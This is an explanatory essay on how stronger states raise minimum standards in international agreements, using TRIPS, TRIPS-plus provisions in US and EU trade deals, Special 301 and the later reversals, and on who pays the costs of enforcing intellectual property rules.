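# Minimum standards in international agreements: how stronger states raise them and who pays for enforcement

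## How treaty minimum standards work and why stronger parties can raise them

Many international agreements set a minimum standard, the least that the agreement requires of every party. A party may do more unless the agreement forbids it. The best-known example is TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property. Rules on nuclear inspection, money laundering and ozone-depleting chemicals also set minimums, and there are now proposals to do the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

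Much of the hard bargaining is over duties above the minimum. A trade deal, a supply condition or a blacklist can leave a country with duties well beyond those in the original agreement, and often with the bill for policing them too. In any one bargain, the stronger party is the side that would lose less if there were no deal. Size helps, but a small country that owns the only mine for some mineral may well be the stronger party in talks about that mineral.

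### The terms, with copyright as the example

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, generally obliges its members to protect a work for at least fifty years after the author's death. This is a minimum standard, so a member can choose to protect works for seventy years instead. If it does so because a trading partner insisted, the extra twenty years are an added obligation, meaning a duty beyond the treaty's minimum that a state accepts at another state's demand. Treaties also often allow exceptions to their rules, and a state that promises another state never to use them takes on an added obligation too.

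A ceiling is a treaty rule that limits how far a party may go beyond the minimum. Berne contains one, since members must let people quote from published works, and a law that gave copyright owners control over every quotation would break the convention. Such ceilings are rare. In *Time for a Paradigm Shift?*, Grosse Ruse-Khan (2009) found that nearly all the limits on owners' rights in intellectual property treaties are optional. An optional limit gives a weaker party little protection, because it can bargain the option away. Even the quotation rule may be weaker than it looks, because Berne lets members make special agreements that grant authors "more extensive rights", and Grosse Ruse-Khan concedes that this arguably covers deals that restrict quotation.

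A ratchet is a process in which each added obligation becomes the starting point for the next demand and is hard to reverse. For example, once a country has promised one partner seventy years of copyright, the next partner starts negotiations by asking for seventy. In *The Global Ratchet for Intellectual Property Rights*, Drahos attributes the ratchet in this field to the United States and the European Union and describes three parts. Both move the talks to another forum when they meet resistance, and both coordinate their bilateral deals with their multilateral ones. Each agreement also has a clause that allows more protection than it requires, or preserves more generous terms agreed elsewhere. The next agreement can therefore set a higher level without contradicting the last, and Drahos says it usually does.

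Drahos was writing as an opponent of the policy, and "usually" should not be read as "always". Grosse Ruse-Khan cites Jean-Frédéric Morin, who examined American trade agreements in 2009 and found that they had only limited success in raising protection outside the countries that had signed them.

Conditional access means making entry to a market, a technology or a financial system depend on accepting added obligations. In the 1980s the United States responded to weak intellectual property protection abroad with its own measures, and Grosse Ruse-Khan (2015) notes that parts of them acted as barriers to imports. Other countries successfully challenged some of these measures under the trade rules then in force, so a state that controls a market cannot always set any entry terms it likes.

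### What treaty law permits

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make, change and end treaties, contains the general law. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state that has not consented. Article 35 requires that the parties intend to create the obligation and that the outside state accept it expressly and in writing. So a group of rich countries can't bind other countries to a stricter rule just by agreeing on it among themselves.

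Two or more parties to a multilateral treaty can, however, modify it between themselves under Article 41. They may do so if the treaty allows it, as Berne does. If the treaty is silent, their agreement must leave the other parties' rights and duties untouched, and it must not depart from a provision in a way that would defeat the purpose of the treaty as a whole. Two Berne members could promise each other's authors seventy years of protection, but they could not agree to cut the protection they owe to authors from a third member. They would normally also have to notify the other parties of their plan.

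Amending a treaty with many parties is slow and sometimes impossible, as the commentary chapter *Article 41. Agreements to modify multilateral treaties between certain of the parties* explains, so states that want higher standards may instead agree on them with a smaller group of parties. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) describes such agreements as a technique often used by parties that are "willing to take more effective or more far-reaching measures".

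Article 52 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* makes a treaty void if a state procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the United Nations Charter. It does not mention economic pressure. On the face of the text, a government counts as "willing", and its signature is valid, even if it signs because it fears losing its largest export market. Some governments have been unhappy with that. When Cuba joined the convention, it declared that the rules on invalid treaties apply to its own earlier treaties, and it singled out those negotiated "under conditions of inequality".

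The United Nations lists 118 parties to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), including China and Malaysia. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. However, lawyers generally regard the convention's central rules as customary law, which also applies to states that are not parties.

### Four routes to a higher minimum

A stronger party that wants more than the minimum has four main ways to get it.

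1. A bilateral or regional treaty. The weaker party signs a new agreement, typically on trade, with the added obligation in one of its chapters. Article 34 is satisfied because the weaker party has consented, and the original agreement stays as it was.
2. Conditions on supply or market access. The stronger party writes the requirement into its own import law, export licence or supply contract. The other country need not sign a treaty at all. It can decline, and then it doesn't get the goods or the customers.
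3. A published list of deficient countries. A government or an international body names the countries that fall short of its standard. The damage can come from third parties, such as banks and investors, who treat a listed country as a worse risk.
4. Amendment of the original agreement. All parties have the right to take part in the negotiation, and under the default rule in Article 40 the result does not bind a party that rejects it. A state that joins afterwards gets the amended version unless it says otherwise.

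Amendment gives weaker parties the most say because they negotiate as a group and can hold out for something in return, as they did for money in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. In bilateral talks, each weaker party negotiates alone. The stronger party can impose a list or a supply condition without negotiating at all.

These routes can be combined. A published list may identify the countries that will face import restrictions, and a country may get off the list by signing a bilateral treaty. A country that has accepted a stricter rule in one forum also has less reason to resist it in the next, since it already bears the cost of complying and may want its competitors to bear it too.

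### Three costs, and who pays them first

People often speak of "the cost" of an international rule as if it were one sum. It is at least three.

Changing the law costs money for drafting, legislative time, a new register or agency, and training judges and officials. The treasury usually pays first, and most of this spending happens once.

Complying with the rule has its own costs. Firms usually pay them first, when they buy licences, refit factories, keep records or give up sales that the rule prohibits. They then pass on what they can, so consumers often pay much of the cost. Where a rule works by keeping a price high, as longer copyright does, consumers pay almost at once. If the consumer is a public library or a state health service, the treasury pays again, this time through that body's budget.

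Enforcement costs are the costs of carrying out inspections and of detecting, prosecuting and punishing breaches. The treasury usually pays these first too, funding customs officers, inspectors, police and courts every year that the rule is in force. A government can shift part of the burden by ordering firms to check their customers and report what they find. The firms then pay first, and their customers face fees, delays or refusals.

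Enforcing a rule can cost far more than obeying it. A ban on selling pirated books costs an honest bookseller almost nothing, but the customs service that has to find pirated copies among incoming goods may need hundreds of staff. Neither Article 34 nor Article 41 allocates these costs. Unless an agreement does so, they fall mostly on the country that took on the obligation, because most of the work is done there.

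### Why a weaker party accepts

An added obligation requires a country's consent, and a country may accept an expensive one because it gets something it values more in return. This surely explains some cases, but the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that in others a government may rationally sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than before.

In *Globalization and Political Conflict*, Gruber (2001) uses the term "go-it-alone power" to explain how open trade arrangements spread. Some states would gain from a new arrangement even if they were its only members, so they go ahead. States that dislike the arrangement would prefer the situation before it existed, but the winners have removed that option, and being excluded is now worse than joining. The losers therefore join, and an observer who sees only their signatures may wrongly conclude that everybody gained.

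This can work without threats. Gruber argues in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999) that Mexico and Canada entered the North American Free Trade Agreement in this way, although both governments intensely disliked it. In *Ruling the World* (2000), he uses the same idea to explain why losers stay in. Many of the winners would still benefit if the losers left, so a threat to leave has little force.

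In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance credits him with new insight into why states join international institutions but disputes his explanation for their growing number and strength. It is also hard to tell whether a government signed gladly or because it feared being left out, since the signature is the same either way and ministers may have reasons to exaggerate their reluctance. The theory applies only where the stronger party would gain even without this particular partner, because a partner it needs can ask for something in return.

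Suppose a stronger party offers a weaker one new access to its market, worth 100 to the weaker party, in return for adopting rules that will cost it 60. The weaker party accepts and is 40 better off. Now suppose the weaker party already has access worth 80, and the stronger party threatens to withdraw it unless the weaker party adopts the same rules. The weaker party accepts again, because refusing would cost it 80, but it ends up 60 worse off than before the threat.

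The threat works only if the weaker party believes it, and the weaker party may doubt it because cutting off trade also hurts the stronger party. If the weaker party thinks the chance of a cutoff is 50 percent, its expected loss from refusing is 40, which is less than the 60 it would lose by giving in. On these figures, it should give in only if it thinks the chance is above 75 percent.

A competitor's signature changes the calculation even without a threat. Return to the offer of new access, and add a neighbour that sells the same goods and has received the same offer. Access is worth 100 to a country that has it alone, but only 50 to each if both have it, since they compete for the same buyers. A country that stays out while its neighbour signs loses 30 of its present sales. The rules still cost 60. The results for the country are:

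| | Neighbour refuses | Neighbour signs |
|---|---|---|
| Country signs | +40 | −10 |
| Country refuses | 0 | −30 |

The country does better by signing, whatever its neighbour does. The neighbour faces the same figures, so both sign, and both end up 10 worse off than if they had both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the stronger party only has to make the offer to each country separately. The two could avoid the loss by refusing together, and Drahos urges developing countries to strengthen what he calls their "fragile cooperation", but each would gain 40 by signing while the other refused.

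The ratchet can leave a country with rules that cost more than the access they protect. Suppose the country that accepted rules costing 60 to keep access worth 80 now faces a second demand, costing another 70. If it could repeal the old rules, it would refuse, because losing 80 of access and saving 60 would leave it only 20 worse off. If it can't repeal them, refusing costs the full 80, so accepting the further 70 is the better choice. Because it can't undo the first decision, it ends up bearing costs of 130 to protect access worth 80, even though each decision made sense at the time.

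These figures are totals for a whole country, but the gains and costs may fall on different groups within it. Exporters may collect most of the 100 while consumers and the treasury pay most of the 60. A government that listens mainly to its exporters could accept rules costing 120 in return for the same access, and this would not make its consent defective under the law of treaties.

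## The TRIPS Agreement and the trade deals that exceed it

The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 1994) came out of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that also created the WTO. It sets minimum standards for copyright, trademarks, patents, industrial designs, chip layouts, trade secrets and geographical indications (product names that refer to a place, such as champagne).

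Of the TRIPS rules, those on patents brought the most change for developing countries. Members must make patents available in all fields of technology, for at least twenty years from the date of filing. Before TRIPS, India, Brazil and many other countries had refused to grant patents on medicines themselves, and Indian firms had built an industry on copying them.

Members must also give the owners of these rights effective ways to enforce them. Courts must be able to order injunctions and damages, customs services must have a procedure for holding suspected counterfeits, and criminal law must punish at least wilful trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale. If a member does not meet these obligations, another member can bring a case at the WTO. If the complaining member wins and the other still does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate against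 the loser's exports.

### What developing countries got in return

Developing countries accepted TRIPS as part of a package. In other agreements of the same round, rich countries promised to phase out their import quotas on textiles and clothing by 2005 and to limit farm protection. Developing countries also hoped that common rules would end American trade sanctions over intellectual property. The TRIPS preamble reflects this hope, stressing "reducing tensions" by settling disputes through multilateral procedures.

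Developing countries could hardly refuse the package. The legal scholar Richard Steinberg has pointed out that the United States and the European Community joined the WTO and then withdrew from its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. That ended their market-access promises to any country that stayed outside the WTO. This is a clear case of what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, because developing countries could not keep the old arrangement even if they preferred it.

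TRIPS itself gives developing countries rather little. Article 66.2 requires developed members to offer their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries (LDCs, a United Nations category for the poorest states), but it sets no amount. Article 67 requires developed members to provide technical and financial help on "mutually agreed terms and conditions", which lets each donor decide how much to offer.

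The more solid concession was extra time to comply. Developed members had one year from the WTO's start on 1 January 1995. Developing countries had until 2000, and those that had to extend product patents to new fields such as medicines could delay doing so until 2005. But during the delay, a country could not change its laws in ways that made them less consistent with TRIPS. A country without drug patents also had to start accepting applications for them in 1995 and, in some cases, give the applicant exclusive marketing rights for up to five years. India therefore built up a queue of applications long before it had to grant any drug patents.

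Least-developed countries (LDCs) originally had until 2006 to apply TRIPS, and members have extended the period three times. The Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021) sets the current deadline at 1 July 2034, or the day a country stops being an LDC if that comes sooner. Until then, LDCs need to apply only Articles 3, 4 and 5, which deal with equal treatment of foreigners. A separate exemption for medicines lasts until 1 January 2033, according to the United Nations' *Special treatment regarding obligations and flexibilities under WTO rules*. It frees LDCs from having to protect pharmaceutical patents or accept applications for them.

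The earlier date applies to some countries. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, notes that a country loses this special treatment as soon as it graduates from the LDC category. According to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, Chad asked on behalf of the LDCs in 2020 for a further twelve years after graduation, but the final decision left this out.

Bangladesh, which has a large pharmaceutical industry, was due to graduate from least developed country (LDC) status in November 2026. In late October, the United Nations General Assembly postponed its graduation to 24 November 2029, according to *Bangladesh's LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). If that date holds, Bangladesh will lose its general TRIPS exemption more than four years before the countries that remain LDCs. Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029* lists drug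 makers among the businesses that could suffer.

### Articles 1.1 and 4

Article 1.1 makes TRIPS a minimum standard. Members "may, but shall not be obliged to" give more extensive protection than the agreement requires, provided the extra protection does not contravene it.

Article 1.1 gives a weaker party some protection against litigation. If Thailand meets the TRIPS minimum, the United States cannot win a WTO case by showing that American law is stricter. But the article doesn't stop the United States from asking Thailand for more in a trade negotiation, or Thailand from agreeing.

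Article 4 of TRIPS is a most-favoured-nation rule, which requires a country to extend to all treaty partners any advantage it grants to one. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that the older Paris and Berne conventions on patents and copyright have no such rule.

1. A country that gives drug companies no exclusive rights over their test data signs a trade agreement with the United States. It promises American companies five years of exclusivity.
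2. Article 4 covers any "advantage, favour, privilege or immunity" concerning the protection of intellectual property. A footnote defines protection to include the availability, scope, maintenance and enforcement of rights, so five years of exclusivity is well within it.
3. The country must give the same five years "immediately and unconditionally" to companies from all other WTO members. A Swiss or Japanese company benefits even though its government has offered nothing.
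4. None of the exemptions helps. Article 4(d) exempts intellectual property agreements that entered into force before the WTO did, on certain conditions. The others deal with general agreements on judicial assistance, with some rules of the Berne and Rome conventions, and with certain rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters. There is no general exemption for later trade agreements.

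Trade in goods works differently, because Article XXIV of the GATT lets the members of a free trade area abolish tariffs for each other and keep them for everyone else. A developing country that accepts stronger patents in exchange for lower tariffs therefore gets the lower tariffs from one partner but has to give the stronger patents to companies from every WTO member.

Suppose the new exclusivity raises the country's medicine costs by 100 a year, with 40 going to American companies and 60 to companies from elsewhere. American negotiators have reason to compensate the country for the 40. The other companies' governments get the benefit without negotiating for it, so nobody has to compensate the country for the 60. The country should therefore refuse unless the American offer is worth at least 100 to it, and an offer that large may cost the United States more than its companies gain.

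In practice, governments usually pass one law for all applicants rather than writing a special rule for American companies and then extending it to others. They do this partly because it is simpler and partly because Article 3 forbids them to treat foreigners worse than their own nationals. Article 4 matters because it prevents a country from limiting the new rules to one partner's companies and keeping the rest under the old ones. It applies even to LDCs, which are exempt from nearly everything else in TRIPS.

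Article 4 doesn't require other countries to adopt the higher standard in their own laws. Swiss companies benefit from it in the country that promised it, but Swiss law doesn't change. A stronger party that wants the same rule everywhere has to negotiate for it repeatedly.

### Three rules that exceed TRIPS

Singapore is useful for comparison because it signed trade agreements with both the United States, in 2003, and the European Union, in 2018. It is rich and not usually seen as a victim, but it had much more to lose from failed talks than either partner. It also charged almost no tariffs, so it had to offer something other than tariff cuts.

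| | TRIPS | United States–Singapore (2003) | European Union–Singapore (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug test data | Protection "against unfair commercial use", with no stated period | At least five years before a rival can rely on the first company's approval | At least five years before a rival can rely on the first company's approval |
| Patent term | At least twenty years from filing, with no duty to extend | Extension for unreasonable delay at the patent office and for time lost in marketing approval | Extension for time lost in marketing approval |
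| Compulsory licences | Conditions on how a member grants them, but no general list of permitted grounds | Only against anti-competitive conduct, for public non-commercial use, or in an emergency | No added limit on the grounds |

Test data are the results of the trials that show a drug to be safe and effective. A generic drug maker normally doesn't repeat these trials. It shows that its product is equivalent to the original, and the regulator relies on the original test data. An exclusivity rule bars the regulator from doing this for a number of years, so the generic maker must either wait or run its own trials. This keeps competitors out even if the drug has no patent.

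Whether TRIPS already requires exclusivity is disputed. Article 39.3 applies if a government demands undisclosed data on a new chemical entity and producing the data took considerable effort. The United States has long argued that protecting such data against unfair commercial use means giving exclusivity for a fixed period. The drafting history supports the opposite view, because negotiators dropped wording from a December 1990 draft that would have prevented reliance on the data for a reasonable time, generally at least five years. No WTO panel has settled the point, but American negotiators put much effort into obtaining five years of exclusivity in bilateral agreements, which suggests that TRIPS did not already require it.

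Patent term extension compensates a company for time lost before it can sell its product. Suppose a company applies for a patent in 2000, the patent office takes seven years to grant it, and the regulator approves the drug in 2012. Under TRIPS the patent may expire in 2020, after eight years of sales. Under the American agreement with Singapore, the company could ask for an extension to cover both the patent office's delay and the regulator's. The European Union asks its trading partners to grant extensions only for the regulator's delay. Its 2010 agreement with South Korea also capped the extension at five years, a rare example of a trade agreement setting a maximum.

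A compulsory licence lets someone use a patented invention without the owner's permission. Article 31 of TRIPS sets many conditions on such licences. The government must consider each case on its merits, the user must normally have tried to get a voluntary licence first, most of the output must go to the domestic market, and the owner must receive adequate payment and have access to an independent review. In an emergency, or for public non-commercial use, the government can waive the requirement to seek a voluntary licence. With one exception, Article 31 doesn't limit the reasons for which a government may grant a compulsory licence. In the 2001 Doha Declaration on public health, WTO members confirmed that each of them is free to decide the grounds for granting one.

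The exception is semiconductor technology, where Article 31(c) allows compulsory licences only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive practices. The American agreement with Singapore applied a similar rule to every field of technology, but also allowed licences in emergencies. Singapore could still authorise a supplier to make a patented drug for its public hospitals, but it could no longer license a private company to sell the drug commercially just because the patent owner had refused reasonable terms. The European Union didn't ask for these restrictions.

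The agreement with the European Union also shows why a country might demand a rule that it already benefits from. Article 4 gave European drug companies the benefit of Singapore's promise to the United States as soon as that promise took effect. But if Singapore and the United States had later agreed to shorten the exclusivity period, the European Union could not have objected. Now that Singapore has made the same promise to the European Union, it would need the consent of both partners to go below five years.

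### How common these rules are

Singapore may be atypical, and a few well-known agreements are a poor basis for claims about trade agreements in general. Jean-Frédéric Morin and Jenny Surbeck (2020), in *Mapping the New Frontier of International IP Law*, therefore built a dataset of TRIPS-plus provisions, which are those that exceed the TRIPS minimum. It records which of 90 types of these provisions each of 126 trade agreements contains.

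Morin and Surbeck found that these provisions are concentrated in agreements between unequal partners, typically with the United States, the European Union or the European Free Trade Association (the group that includes Switzerland and Norway) on one side. This pattern is consistent with the stronger parties demanding the provisions. If countries adopted such rules mainly because they suited their own industries, the longest chapters on intellectual property should appear in agreements between rich countries with large drug companies.

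Another explanation is that two rich countries may already have similar laws, and so have little reason to write them into a treaty. The pattern also does not show whether the weaker party was coerced or well paid, because both would produce the same text. A dataset of this kind also records only what governments promised, and a government may sign a provision and then delay carrying it out for a decade.

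### Special 301

Since 1989, under a provision known as Special 301, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) has published a yearly review of other countries' intellectual property laws. USTR places countries that raise concerns on a Watch List and those that raise more serious concerns on a Priority Watch List. Neither list carries an automatic penalty. The law provides a third category, Priority Foreign Country, for the worst offenders, which normally leads to a formal investigation and can end in trade sanctions.

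No treaty authorises these reports, and a country can appear in them without breaking one. When Congress brought American law into line with the WTO agreements in 1994, it specified that a country may fail to give adequate protection even if it complies with TRIPS. The USTR therefore applies a higher standard than the minimum TRIPS was supposed to settle.

In late 2006 and early 2007, Thailand's government announced compulsory licences for two HIV medicines and a heart drug. The USTR moved Thailand to the Priority Watch List in 2007 and gave the licences as one reason. It acknowledged that WTO rules allow countries to issue such licences, but complained about a lack of transparency and due process in how Thailand issued them.

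The United States can back up the reports with trade penalties. In 1997 it withdrew about half of Argentina's duty-free preferences in a dispute over pharmaceutical patents. Such preferences are voluntary, so withdrawing them is much easier to defend under trade rules than raising a tariff that the United States has promised to keep low. Ukraine, which had not yet joined the WTO, faced a harsher penalty. The USTR named it a Priority Foreign Country in 2001 over pirated compact discs, and in January 2002 the United States put punitive tariffs on about $75 million of its exports.

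WTO membership gives some protection against sanctions of that kind. The European Community challenged the underlying American law, and a WTO panel accepted it in 1999 only because the United States had promised not to declare a breach of WTO rules before the WTO's own procedure was complete. The United States must bring any complaint that a member has violated TRIPS to the WTO. It has no case there against a member whose laws comply with TRIPS but fall short of American wishes, so it must rely on trade preferences, diplomacy and the list.

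Signing a trade agreement does not reliably get a country off the list. Chile's agreement with the United States took effect in 2004, but the USTR still had Chile on the Priority Watch List in 2025, largely because it thought Chile had not done what it promised. In this case, the USTR is using the list to enforce an obligation that the agreement added.

### The ratchet argument and the case for a fair exchange

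Drahos would see all this as an example of the ratchet. In *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), the political scientist Susan Sell traces TRIPS to a committee of about a dozen American corporations. They persuaded their own government, then won over business federations in Europe and Japan, and presented negotiators with a detailed proposal.

In *TRIPS Was Never Enough* (2011), Sell argues that this coalition treated the 1994 agreement as a starting point. Developing countries had organised within the WTO, and the Doha Declaration was one result. Supporters of stronger rights responded by turning to bilateral and regional trade agreements, and to smaller groups of like-minded states such as the one that drafted the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Developing countries had less support from each other in these negotiations.

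International intellectual property treaties are usually justified on the grounds that uniform rules create certainty and reduce trade barriers. *The Harmonization Myth in International Intellectual Property Law* argues that a drive to maximise protection explains the treaties better, since a treaty that sets minimum standards but no maximum does not make laws uniform. Kur (2009), in *International Norm-Making in the Field of Intellectual Property*, thinks the minimum-rights approach caused few problems under the old Paris and Berne conventions and became potentially dangerous only with TRIPS and what followed.

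Some parts of TRIPS favour stronger protection. Article 24.1 commits members to negotiate about increasing the protection of individual geographical indications for wines and spirits. Article 71.2 creates a short route for amendments that raise protection, but not for those that lower it, and only to levels that all WTO members have already accepted in another multilateral agreement. I wouldn't make too much of Article 71.2, since the proposal needs a consensus and any member can block it.

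Drahos and Sell attribute these agreements to pressure, but the agreements' defenders see them as trades. Michael Ryan's *Knowledge Diplomacy* (1998) describes TRIPS as a bargain in which countries that cared little for patents got something they wanted in textiles or agriculture. The same logic applies to bilateral agreements. A government that wants tariff-free access to the American market has to offer something in return, and strong patent rights may be the easiest concession to make.

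Defenders also argue that stronger protection pays for itself by attracting investment. In the early 1990s, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked about a hundred American manufacturing firms how much a country's intellectual property protection affected their decisions to invest there. It mattered a good deal to chemical and drug companies, especially when they were deciding whether to build research facilities or transfer their newest technology, but hardly mattered to any firm opening a sales office. This is decent evidence that very weak protection deters some investors. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of TRIPS-plus rules, because a company that would avoid a country without drug patents may not care whether the patents last twenty years or twenty-two.

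How much market access a country gains from a trade agreement depends largely on what it had before. Peru and Colombia already sold many goods to the United States duty-free under a preference scheme for Andean countries. Congress had to keep renewing the scheme, and it was due to expire at the end of 2006, just as the two governments were completing their trade talks. A permanent agreement was better than a scheme that could lapse, but much of what it offered them was a continuation of the access they already had.

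Both sides are partly right. Governments did consent, often for understandable reasons, and the ratchet argument is compatible with that. The two sides disagree about whether governments can lower the obligations again when the bargain changes.

### Three times the rules came down

In May 2007 the Bush administration and the Democrats who had just taken control of Congress agreed on a new template for pending trade agreements, which softened the drug rules for Peru, Colombia and Panama. These countries could now choose whether to extend patent terms for medicines and whether to make drug regulators check for patents before approving a generic. They still had to grant exclusivity for test data, normally for five years, but that period could start with the first approval in the United States if the country relied on that approval and acted quickly on the application. The new texts also made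 clear that the exclusivity rule could not stop a country from protecting public health under the Doha Declaration.

Peru and Colombia had signed the stricter version in 2006, so this was a retreat. But five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, whose agreement with the United States dated from 2004, had to keep the old rules.

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016, with an intellectual property chapter that the United States had pushed hard for. The United States withdrew in January 2017. The other eleven went ahead with the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which suspended 22 provisions of the original text. Half of these were in the intellectual property chapter, including both kinds of patent term extension, the exclusivity rules for test data, special protection for biologics (drugs made from living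 cells, such as antibodies) and a copyright term of seventy years after the author's death.

The American withdrawal was a natural experiment. Once the United States was no longer demanding these rules or offering its market in return, the remaining governments set them aside within a year. Evidently most of them had regarded the provisions as a burden. The defenders can say that governments accepted the obligations in exchange for market access and dropped them when that access was gone. The episode also supports Drahos and Sell, since it shows how little support the rules had apart from the American demand.

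However, the eleven suspended the provisions rather than deleting them, and can restore them by agreement, which would be useful if the United States ever wanted to return. Australia, Chile, Peru and Singapore also already had bilateral agreements with the United States that contained versions of the same rules, and the suspension did not affect those agreements.

The third reversal came in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement. The version signed in November 2018 required at least ten years of exclusivity for biologics, compared with eight under Canadian law. House Democrats objected, and in December 2019 the three governments signed a protocol that removed the requirement.

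The Democrats were concerned about American law as well as Canadian and Mexican patients. American law gives biologics twelve years of exclusivity, and some members of Congress wanted to reduce that. A treaty minimum of ten years would have limited how far they could cut it. A trade agreement can constrain the stronger party's legislature too, and legislators who see this may oppose an obligation that their own negotiators demanded.

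These cases disprove the ratchet argument if it means that protection can only increase. I think a more careful version still holds, because of when the retreats happened. Peru's agreement took effect in 2009, two years after the new template. The Trans-Pacific Partnership had not entered into force when its members suspended the provisions. The biologics rule was dropped more than six months before the USMCA took effect. In all three cases governments withdrew a demand before it took effect, so none of them repealed a treaty rule under which companies were already selling drugs, which is the step that should be difficult if the ratchet argument is right.

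Each change also originated in Washington. Democrats in Congress forced two of them, and an American president triggered the third by withdrawing. Campaigners and foreign governments had opposed these provisions for years, and their arguments surely helped. But weaker parties did not get a rule reduced while the United States was united in wanting it.

Changes to the copyright term are perhaps the best evidence for Drahos. Canada and New Zealand both had a term of fifty years after the author's death, and the 2018 suspension let them keep it. Canada then promised the United States seventy years in the USMCA and changed its law at the end of 2022. New Zealand conceded the same term to the European Union, which had not been part of the original negotiation, in a trade agreement that took effect in 2024 and gave New Zealand four years to comply.

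### Ceilings inside TRIPS

One remedy for rising minimum standards is to set a ceiling on protection. Grosse Ruse-Khan argues that TRIPS and the GATT already contain some ceilings, and that countries under-used them in the WTO's first twenty years. He is concerned about trade, because TRIPS-plus rules have spread from one agreement to the next without coordination, and a country that protects intellectual property too aggressively can keep out legitimate goods as a tariff would. He wants WTO members to rely on the existing ceilings more often and, ideally, to negotiate more specific ones.

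Extra protection can be challenged under the proviso in Article 1.1, which says that it must not contravene TRIPS. The clearest example of a rule it could contravene is in Article 37.1. If someone buys a product containing an illegally copied chip layout, and had no reason to know about the copying, "no Member shall consider unlawful" the act of importing or selling it. A country that punished the buyer for doing so would breach TRIPS, even if its aim was to protect chip designers.

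TRIPS also limits how members enforce intellectual property rights. Under Article 41.1, members must apply their procedures in a way that avoids barriers to legitimate trade and provides safeguards against abuse. If customs officers hold goods at a company's request and nobody starts legal proceedings within ten working days, they must normally release the goods, though this period can be extended once by another ten working days. Courts must have the power to make a company pay compensation if it had goods held wrongfully. These rules protect importers and defendants, so a member can't satisfy them by giving right holders more power.

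India and Brazil tried to use such limits after Dutch customs stopped a shipment of losartan, a blood-pressure drug, in December 2008. The shipment was travelling from India to Brazil. No patent covered the drug in either country, but a company held one in the Netherlands. The two governments opened WTO disputes in 2010. India and the European Union reached an understanding the following year, and no panel ruled on whether a country may use its patent law to stop goods that are only passing through.

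The three TRIPS-plus rules on medicines are harder to challenge. Article 31 sets conditions for countries that choose to grant compulsory licences, so a country that promises to grant fewer of them does not breach the article. Test data exclusivity gives owners more protection than Article 39.3 clearly requires, but the article does not forbid the extra protection. In both cases, countries may limit owners' rights but do not have to.

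Patent term extension is more open to challenge under TRIPS. Article 27.1 requires members to make patent rights available without discrimination as to the field of technology, and extensions for marketing approval usually benefit only drugs and farm chemicals. Canada raised this objection against the European Community in 1998 but never took the case to a panel. A ruling in its favour would have cast doubt on every later agreement with such a clause. A country that has promised these extensions to the United States or the European Union would now be challenging a term of its own trade agreement, and could lose the market access it received in return. A challenge is more likely to come from a third country whose exporters lose sales, as Indian exporters did when customs officers stopped the losartan.

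## What stronger intellectual property rules cost, and who pays

TRIPS describes intellectual property rights as private rights. A publisher decides who may print a book and whom to sue for copying it, and it hires its own lawyers in a civil case. But the public pays for the judge and for the customs officers who open a suspicious container. If the copying is a crime, the public also pays for the police, the prosecutor and the prison.

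Taxpayers fund the enforcement of intellectual property rights, just as they fund the police who protect private houses. But in most developing countries foreigners own most of the patents and many of the valuable trademarks and copyrights, so local taxpayers fund enforcement that largely benefits companies abroad. Some of the benefit stays in the country, because local musicians sell more records, drivers avoid fake brake pads, and legal shops pay taxes that pirates don't.

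### Article 41.5 and how later agreements narrow it

Developing countries saw the problem during the TRIPS negotiations, and India proposed a clause to deal with it. Under Article 41.5, members need not set up special courts for intellectual property. The enforcement part of TRIPS also does not create "any obligation with respect to the distribution of resources" between enforcing intellectual property rights and enforcing the law in general, so a government with forty detectives can assign all of them to murders and robberies.

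A member must still have the required procedures despite the clause. Its judges must have the power to order an injunction against a pirate, even if the courts are so slow that few owners ask for one. Article 41.1 also requires the procedures to permit "effective action" against infringement. A government that never enforces its laws would presumably breach that duty at some point, but no WTO panel has said when.

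Some later trade agreements keep this protection. Seuba (2014) cites two European Union examples in *Implementation Issues Arising from Intellectual Property Chapters Contained in Trade Agreements*. The agreement with Colombia and Peru repeats the rule on resources almost word for word, and under the agreement with the Caribbean states, enforcement should take account of their development needs.

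American agreements from the 2000s typically also repeat the rule, but add that a government's decisions about resources do not excuse it from complying with the rest of the chapter. The rest of the chapter also requires several things that TRIPS only permits.

1. Border measures. TRIPS requires customs to act when an owner applies to have suspected counterfeit or pirated imports stopped. Members may let customs act without an application, and may cover exports and goods in transit, but they don't have to. The American agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic requires both.
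2. Prosecution without a complaint. TRIPS doesn't say who must start a criminal case. The American agreements require that the authorities be able to start one on their own initiative, at least for counterfeiting and piracy.
3. Fixed damages. Under TRIPS, a court must be able to award compensation for the owner's loss, and a member may also allow damages set in advance by law. The American agreements generally make such damages compulsory for copyright piracy and trademark counterfeiting, as an alternative that the owner can choose.

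The first two shift work from the owner to the state. An owner who applies to customs has usually identified the shipment already, and customs can require the owner to pay a deposit. When customs officers act on their own initiative, they have to find the shipment themselves. Fixed damages cost the treasury little directly, since the defendant pays them. They save the owner the expense of proving its loss, and the defendant may pay more than the owner lost.

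A government could recover some of its costs by charging rights owners for storing and destroying seized goods. Several American agreements also limit these charges by forbidding fees high enough to unreasonably deter owners from using the procedure.

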